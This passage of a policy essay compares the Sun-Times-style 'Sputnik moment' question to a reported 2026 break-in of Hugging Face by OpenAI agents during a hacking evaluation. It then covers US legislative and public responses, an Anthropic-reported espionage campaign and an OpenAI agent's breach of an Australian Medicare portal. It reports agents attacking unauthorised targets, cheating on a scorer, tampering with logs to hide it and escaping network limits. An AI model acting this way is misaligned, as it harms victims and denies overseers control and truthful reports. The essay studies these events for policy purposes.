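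Readers have to rely on OpenAI for an account of the missed warnings, and it is fairly candid about them. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the failure to monitor the agents properly deserves at least as much blame as their motives. The meaning of an agent's written reasoning is open to dispute, but people made the decision not to stop the run in June.

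The remedy after Sputnik was simply more rockets. Fixing the causes of the break-in would take fairer tests, tighter isolation, better software, quicker responses to alarms and changes to training. A country can do all of these without having a more powerful AI than its rival. But they are hard to turn into a slogan. This lack of focus makes a race less likely, though it could also make a campaign for safety harder to organize.

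### An American company as the author

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of a cyberattack driven by an AI agent. Until 21 July, people could still suspect a criminal group or a foreign government.

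The company responsible was OpenAI, one of the best-known in the United States. The Soviet Union had claimed Sputnik as an achievement, but OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the break-in under a headline saying that it and Hugging Face would "partner to address security incident during model evaluation." Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted the sort of questions people ask after a company has an accident, about liability and disclosure standards.

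Sputnik set off a race partly because a foreign rival had launched it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in belonged to OpenAI, an American company, so the United States had no foreign lead to close, and building more agents like them would not have protected anyone from these. Washington could also restrain OpenAI by law, which it could never do to Soviet rocket designers. Restricting OpenAI's agents would directly reduce the danger they posed, whereas giving up American rockets in 1957 would have left the Soviet ones in place.

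Some senators at the September hearing still worried that slowing down would help China. Their argument holds as long as China is a competitor, even if it had no part in the break-in. The fact that someone in the United States was responsible therefore weakens the case for a race but does not settle the question.

The identity of the victim probably softened the alarm as well. Hugging Face is an AI company and had little reason to want the public to turn against AI. After using AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, it even concluded that defenders needed more AI. Commercial models had blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A hospital whose patients had been harmed might have been less forgiving and less likely to call for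 more AI.

### Nothing to look at

Unlike Sputnik, the break-in gave the public nothing to see or hear. It left traces in server logs and the agents' records, and almost everything outsiders knew came from the companies involved or from investigators OpenAI had given access.

The facts came out in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by unknown agents, and on 21 July OpenAI identified them as its own. International coverage the next day included Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), whose headline was about as frightening as anything published about Sputnik. But when journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the incident on 23 July, he said the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported the following day that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not said when it would be released.

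The message board, perhaps the most alarming part, became public only on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August ran to 37 pages, and METR and Redwood's ran to 91 (Fortune, 2026). Details of the missed warnings became public only then, more than six weeks after the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that the companies also revised their statements. OpenAI, for example, added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other companies' services.

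The closest match in 1957 is the Soviet missile test of August, which the public also knew about only from an announcement. The break-in was better documented, because the victim and the company responsible gave matching accounts and METR could examine roughly 1,300 of the agents' records itself. But METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI models to read more material than a human team could have finished in that time. The public could do little to check the story beyond deciding whose account to trust.

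The incident may still have frightened people as much as Sputnik did, since a story that gets worse over six weeks can hold attention longer than one that breaks in a night. But the whole country never noticed the same thing on the same evening, and the worst details came out after OpenAI had begun to explain what it was doing about them.

### An accident that also showed skill

Awkwardly, the incident also resembled Sputnik in being an impressive technical performance. OpenAI's announcement described it as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Some of that wording could appear in an advertisement. The technical report calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents taking offensive action without authorization, and says they went from running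 code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

METR's findings support the view that the agents were capable. The agents divided up the work, passed their notes to successors and persuaded those with little time left that they should risk failing their own tasks to help the others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that within four hours they found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym.

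OpenAI had some interest in making its agents look formidable, since a break-in by a brilliant machine is less embarrassing than one that took advantage of exposed passwords and an ignored alarm. The agents were also less effective than they appear from the numbers. They got in each other's way, made confident predictions that proved wrong, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. METR found no sign that they achieved their main goal, fooling the scorer, and it could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

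A rival government could still read the reports and conclude that American models can break into a well-defended company without human direction. That would be an American achievement of a sort, even though no American intended it. The rival's military planners might want the same ability, and the people who defend its networks might want better AI. OpenAI also recommends deeper use of AI for defense, predicting that attackers will soon use groups of agents deliberately.

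The strength of this incentive depends on whether a rival values hacking skill that its owner cannot control. Sputnik went where its designers sent it, and that was much of the reason the R-7, the rocket that launched it, was frightening as a weapon. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had chosen as a target, then attacked OpenAI's own network. A government that wanted a dependable weapon would first have to learn to control such agents. A government worried about falling behind might build them now and work on controlling them later.

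## How firms, voters and governments responded to the break-in

Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had a new space agency, a new military research agency and a law that paid for science teaching. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the US response consisted of a few short pauses by AI companies, a voluntary agreement at the White House and many bills that Congress had not passed. Some of these responses slowed work on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Others encouraged faster work, usually in the name of staying ahead of China, and quite a few did neither. We also need to ask whether each response would have happened without the break-in.

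### Companies paused, but not for long

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. A month later it reported that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

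More pauses followed in September. OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

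All of this counts as slowing, and the August measures are about the most direct response anyone made to the break-in. The September measures had new triggers, though the break-in had probably made OpenAI quicker to react. In June it had let the same hacking test continue after a security alert. The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, less than two months after the attack.

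Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged a slower pace of AI development in an essay of 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade," so the break-in was not the only source of concern about AI at the time.

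Amodei and the others wanted everyone to slow down, whereas in 1957 the people with rockets wanted to go faster, and the secretary of the Army was offering his spare rockets three days after Sputnik. Still, a company that wants everyone to slow down won't necessarily do so alone. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, gave a plausible explanation in an interview reported in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. He said the companies know that AI needs guardrails, but a company that adopts them alone will lose to a competitor that doesn't. If he is right, Amodei and the others were asking for someone to restrain all of them at once, most obviously the US government.

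### The government did not want to slow them down

President Trump replied to the executives on 14 September, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. According to CBS News, Trump opposes guardrails because he wants to win the race with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House was already about to recess until after the November midterm elections.

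Trump had made American dominance in AI official policy in January 2025, a year and a half before the break-in. His refusal of guardrails therefore belongs on the racing side, but it shows only that the break-in didn't change his mind, since he was already racing before September 2026.

Some senators worried about China at a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI." Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told the senators that recent incidents with agents were "our warning shots." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, replied in effect that this left lawmakers stuck, since slowing down could put the United States behind if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

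Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted this. He asked why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. Even Ernst, by Liu's account, wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development. She argued against stopping, but she did not present the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the country to build faster, which the Sputnik pattern would require.

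The remark closest to that pattern came from Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level at which they could "also feel the risks." The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, takes the quotation from Reuters and adds that Xu acknowledged a need for balance.

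Xu was treating an American accident as a sign of an American lead. A rival planner could reason the same way from the reports on the break-in, and Xu, an influential figure, was already at least halfway there. But he also had a commercial interest, because Huawei sells AI chips and would benefit from faster Chinese AI development. It shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

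The Chinese government's response was mixed and did not amount to a program to catch up after the break-in. It dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and regarded calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. But in September it published a new version of its AI safety framework, which warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether this might escape human control.

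Calls to develop AI faster for defense were fairly modest. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both recommended that defenders use AI more. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending legislation by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists proposals for government and industry to deploy AI that detects attacks and repairs software flaws. These proposals call for wider use of existing models at least as much as for building better ones.

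Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the Senate hearing about an attempt to hack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the utility had changed its default ones. Gaudette asked for better information sharing and a clearer federal contact during an attack for American utilities, many of which lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. These measures, like changing default passwords, don't require a more powerful AI model than China's.

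The House version of the annual defense bill contains a framework for deploying AI models faster across the Defense Department and a program for reporting AI incidents there, but neither was a response to the break-in. The House Armed Services Committee approved both provisions on 4 June, more than a month before the first agent reached Hugging Face (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The full House passed the bill on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

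Investment is even harder to interpret. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were planning to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count. Most of it was for the data centers and chips behind AI. High spending in the autumn therefore doesn't show whether the break-in sped up the race, because the companies had committed to it in the spring. It does suggest that the break-in did not frighten investors much. In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. What the agents could do may have impressed a few investors, but OpenAI's revenue was also growing very quickly, and the two effects can't be separated.

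### Two agreements that left the pace alone

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A good auditor might have caught some of what OpenAI missed in June. But the accord does not limit what the companies may build or how soon, so it does not change the pace of the race.

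Around the time of a September summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Governments had accepted a broader duty of this kind after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. According to the Korea Times, the new channel is weak because it comes into use only after something has gone wrong and because either side can refuse to answer. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. Thorbecke would rather have companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

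A government also can't report an attack that the company responsible hasn't noticed, and OpenAI did not know about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face for a week. Still, the agreement is a real difference from 1957, when the Eisenhower administration was inclined to refuse even a small Soviet offer to cooperate.

### The Kill Switch Act and the breach it may leave out

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cited the break-in and claimed that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" it.

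The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cover only systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

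After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Everything depends on what a covered incident is, and the bill lists four kinds:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
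- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring
- the system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The July attack seems to fit the last two well, since the agents went after a company that nobody had given them as a target and spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming," which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, "or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were in the middle of a structured test. Tom's Hardware concluded in July that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

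Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes a second gap: the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment," and that OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers in that sense on 12 July. The lawyer could argue that the test stopped being a test when the agents got out. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and ExploitGym, the hacking test in question, was certainly structured. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to the test environment. Some exclusion does seem necessary, since testers provoke bad behavior deliberately and nobody wants a federal report each time they succeed.

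The sponsors of the bill about the break-in most likely left the break-in out because they wrote the text before they knew about it. The version on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the attack.

The sponsors also had in mind an earlier episode, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. In an article arguing for the bill, Lieu complained that Washington had improvised with a trade rule "never designed for AI emergencies." The break-in gave him a better argument for a bill he already had, much as Sputnik did for the sponsors of the 1958 education act.

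The bill also probably wouldn't have changed much in July if it had applied. OpenAI went public the day after it realized that its agents were responsible, well within 15 days. It also had a way to stop the test, but nobody saw what the agents were doing and decided that it was worth stopping. The threat of a fine might make a company more alert, but having a shutdown capability doesn't ensure that anyone will know when to use it. Rep. Ted Lieu's office acknowledges that the bill would also leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

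The bill would slow AI development only in an emergency, and some of its supporters expect it to speed development up. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said when he introduced it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called it the braking system "that lets American AI accelerate." These arguments are partly meant to persuade Republicans, but they mean that support for the bill is not necessarily support for slowing down.

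By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists no new cosponsors between 23 July and 15 September, then ten by 5 October. The summer recess explains some of the gap, but the ten also joined in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so it is hard to say which event moved them. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wanted a vote before the new Congress took over on 3 January.

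### Many bills and no single goal

After Sputnik, the United States' first goal was to launch its own satellite. The break-in had many causes, from impossible test questions to ignored alarms, and members of Congress focused on different ones. The proposals below, most of them from Crowell & Moring's survey, are only some of those circulating by November.

| Proposal | Main remedy | The problem it assumes |
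|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down | Nobody can stop a system in time |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, and a federal power to suspend development | Outsiders can't see what companies are doing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for tracking and controlling agents | Organizations lose sight of their agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Lawsuits against developers and operators over hacking | Companies don't pay for the damage |
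| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | The technology is too dangerous |

The difficulty is that all five of these diagnoses fit the break-in at least partly. Hawley, who supports making companies liable, said at the September hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it." Without waiting for a new law, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

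Only some of the proposals were responses to the break-in. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it, but the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released on 4 June. They split the draft into 11 bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

By November the argument over the FRONTIER Act was largely about whether federal rules should replace stricter state ones. Trahan was rewriting the bill to leave the state rules in place, and Obernolte had not agreed. Such disputes are normal in lawmaking, but this one did not directly address how to stop agents from breaking into companies.

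The White House had also begun to act before July. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to volunteer their models for tests of hacking ability and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, predicts that after a bad enough accident, better-informed groups will rally around "ban superintelligence" because it is a simple goal that is easy to explain. He may well be right about the slogan, but it would not work like the goal of launching a satellite, because people would have to agree on when someone had broken the ban.

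The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into secured systems in July, and few people would call them superintelligent.

Wiblin also argues that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for acting on AI. He wants AI development to slow down, so he has a reason to see momentum, but the timing of the bills and cosponsors fits his claim. But a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin guesses that getting those votes would require another event at least as shocking.

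### What voters were angry about

Americans disliked AI before the break-in. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI mostly hurts privacy and 13% said it mostly helps, while 56% said it mostly hurts job creation and 21% said it mostly helps (Balara, 2026). None of these results concerned accidents.

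Few voters treated AI as a priority, however. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of respondents chose AI as the single biggest issue facing the country, while 29% chose the cost of living. Another 3% named AI as the second biggest issue.

In the midterms on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The difference between this figure and the 1% in June should not be credited to the break-in, because voters in the exit poll could call several issues important, whereas Echelon's respondents had to pick one.

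The exit poll question also put AI and data centers together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes CBS's result as being about "AI data centers," while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes NBC's as being about "AI and data centers." The two may be the same finding, since the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters on behalf of several news organizations, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). The full sample had a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points, but that doesn't help distinguish a voter angry about an electricity bill from a voter afraid of rogue agents if both give the same answer.

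Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the best evidence on why people opposed data centers, a survey of 1,000 adults in August, after the break-in was public. In the survey, 65% opposed building data centers in their communities. When people explained why in their own words, 28% of answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Fear of accidents would fall into that last group, along with many other concerns, so it was probably a minor part of the anger.

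In a PBS story from the campaign by Lisa Desjardins, local critics of data centers complained about noise, property values, energy and water. The backlash was well underway a year before the break-in. In a September 2025 poll, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby (Fortune, 2025).

The two kinds of worry overlap. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good, who are the majority, tend to oppose a data center in their area. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. But neither concern decided the election, which CBS News (2026) attributes mainly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump. Wiblin, who has every reason to emphasize AI's role, ranks it fourth or fifth among the causes.

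Voters may have done more to slow AI than anyone responding to the break-in. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers and related construction, mainly because they did not want a large, loud building next door. The measures included a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, though one of the 40, in Kansas, was about battery storage. If the measures survive, they will make computing power harder to expand.

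### A spy scandal moved faster

The AI measures that made the most progress in Congress that autumn followed a separate alarm over alleged Chinese spying. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer that already faced accusations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia then lost about $1 trillion in market value and that the board reinstated him after 11 days, under pressure from Trump. China denies the spying allegation.

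Members of both parties used the scandal to press for three bills on chips. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the sponsors cited Nvidia and Megaspeed, and the break-in does not appear among their reasons. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies in allied countries, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed agreed to put them in the annual defense bill. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

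The scandal had several features of the Sputnik shock that the break-in lacked. The alleged culprit was a foreign rival, and the remedy followed directly from the complaint. Senator Elizabeth Warren could state most of it in one sentence, which nobody did for ExploitGym: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China."

The comparison slightly overstates the scandal's effect, because the chip bills had a long head start. Republicans were already fighting over the AI Overwatch Act in January, as Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes. A similar measure had passed the Senate the year before, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the defense bill. It also helped that the chip bills could be attached to a bill that reliably passes. The Kill Switch Act had neither advantage, so the nature of the accident only partly explains its slow progress.

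Chip controls are a racing measure, but they aim to hold China back and do nothing directly to speed up American work. People who disagree about the race can still support them. Wiblin likes them because they would strengthen the American position if the United States sought a treaty to slow AI down. A former congressman opposes them in Townhall because he wants the United States to win the race. He voted in 1998 to restrict exports of American satellites, and he recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts.

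The Trump administration had settled for a voluntary accord after the break-in, but the scandal led it to tighten its chip controls. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. On 16 November, less than three weeks after the New York Times story, the department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

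## Incidents in which model, operator and victim belong to different countries

People can build an AI model in one country, run it from a second and do harm with it in a third. Blame could then fall on the model's maker, its operator or either one's government. Responsibility for Sputnik was clearer, because Soviet engineers had launched a Soviet satellite on a Soviet rocket. The Hugging Face break-in was just as simple, since an American company's agents had attacked another American company, but it lacked the foreign culprit that supporters of the chip bills could point to. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much the outcome can vary when several countries are involved.

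| Incident | Model | Operator | Victim | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Claude (American) | Hackers working for the Chinese state, by Anthropic's account | About 30 targets in several countries | China, according to Anthropic; AI itself, according to some others |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model (American) | OpenAI (American) | An Australian government agency | OpenAI, for the breach and for reporting it late |
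| Kimi K3 test, August 2026 | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Frontier Security (American) | Nobody | The model's missing guardrails, or the test's faulty setup |

### An American model and a Chinese operator

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of a hacking operation it had detected two months earlier. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

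Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. But people also chose the targets and decided which stolen data to keep, and blame depends almost entirely on those decisions, even if they were a small share of the work.

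Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's full report names no victims and no Chinese agency, and it does not explain how the company concluded that a state was behind the attack. Some security researchers complained that it also left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders use to test an attribution. Anthropic admits that it could see only what the attackers did with Claude, and that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

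Anthropic, too, had an interest in attributing the attack to a foreign state, because a company whose product was used to break into government agencies looks better if a state misused it. That does not make the attribution false, and Anthropic presumably has account records that it would not want to publish. But the public has only the company's word that the Chinese state was involved.

Coverage of the attack did not settle on one culprit. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had orchestrated the attack. A trade publication ran the headline *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. These are only two examples, but they show that the attack could be attributed to either the operator or the model.

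Members of Congress were divided too. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, blamed the technology and wrote on X that AI would destroy us soon unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The House Homeland Security Committee treated the affair as a foreign adversary's use of a commercial product and asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

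GTG-1002 resembled the Sputnik shock more closely than the Hugging Face break-in did, because the alleged attacker was a foreign rival. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on its own rocket. If Chinese hackers chose an American model for their attack, they revealed no Chinese lead that the United States had to close. An American company could also provide part of the remedy, and Anthropic did so by banning the accounts and improving its detection of misuse.

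Anthropic nonetheless saw the attack as a reason to keep developing models that hackers can misuse on this scale. It argued in its report that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense. Americans reasoned similarly about rockets in 1957. Anthropic's argument may be right, but the company has a financial interest in it because it sells Claude.

### An ally's company and an Australian victim

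On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password, read parts of some internal files, and left a small test file behind.

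OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the Australian government reported none either. The direct harm was far smaller than that of the 2022 theft of personal and health claims data from the insurer Medibank, which affected 9.7 million people. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that the Medicare breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but Anthropic had already reported that Claude got into government agencies in 2025. The Medicare breach was new because no human had wanted it to happen.

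OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts."

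Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

Albanese blamed the company. He said he had conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, and he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Australian ministers were also in disputes with American technology firms over copyright and a ban on social media for children, but they treated the breach as a company's misconduct rather than an act of the United States.

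A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated." Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said OpenAI now monitored its training runs in real time, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

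The hearing also showed that OpenAI's agents had affected at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations around the world, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The victim's government may therefore learn of such an accident only if the foreign company that caused it reports it.

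On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for lax security, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a new crime of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

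OpenAI will probably escape punishment. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of Australian press reports. Their explanation leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law.

The breach only partly explains the new rules. Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation earlier in the year, and Australians were wary of AI before they heard about the Medicare breach. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. But the review and its recommendations were a direct response to the breach, and they were all about control. The nearest thing to a call for more AI came from Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, who wanted the government to use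 it to find flaws before attackers do.

However, Australia is a poor test of whether such a fright can start a race, because it has no frontier AI company. It also wants American AI companies to invest there, so it had good reason to keep its complaint narrow. If a rival's agent attacked a country with its own frontier models, that country would have other options and might be less patient.

### A Chinese model and an American test

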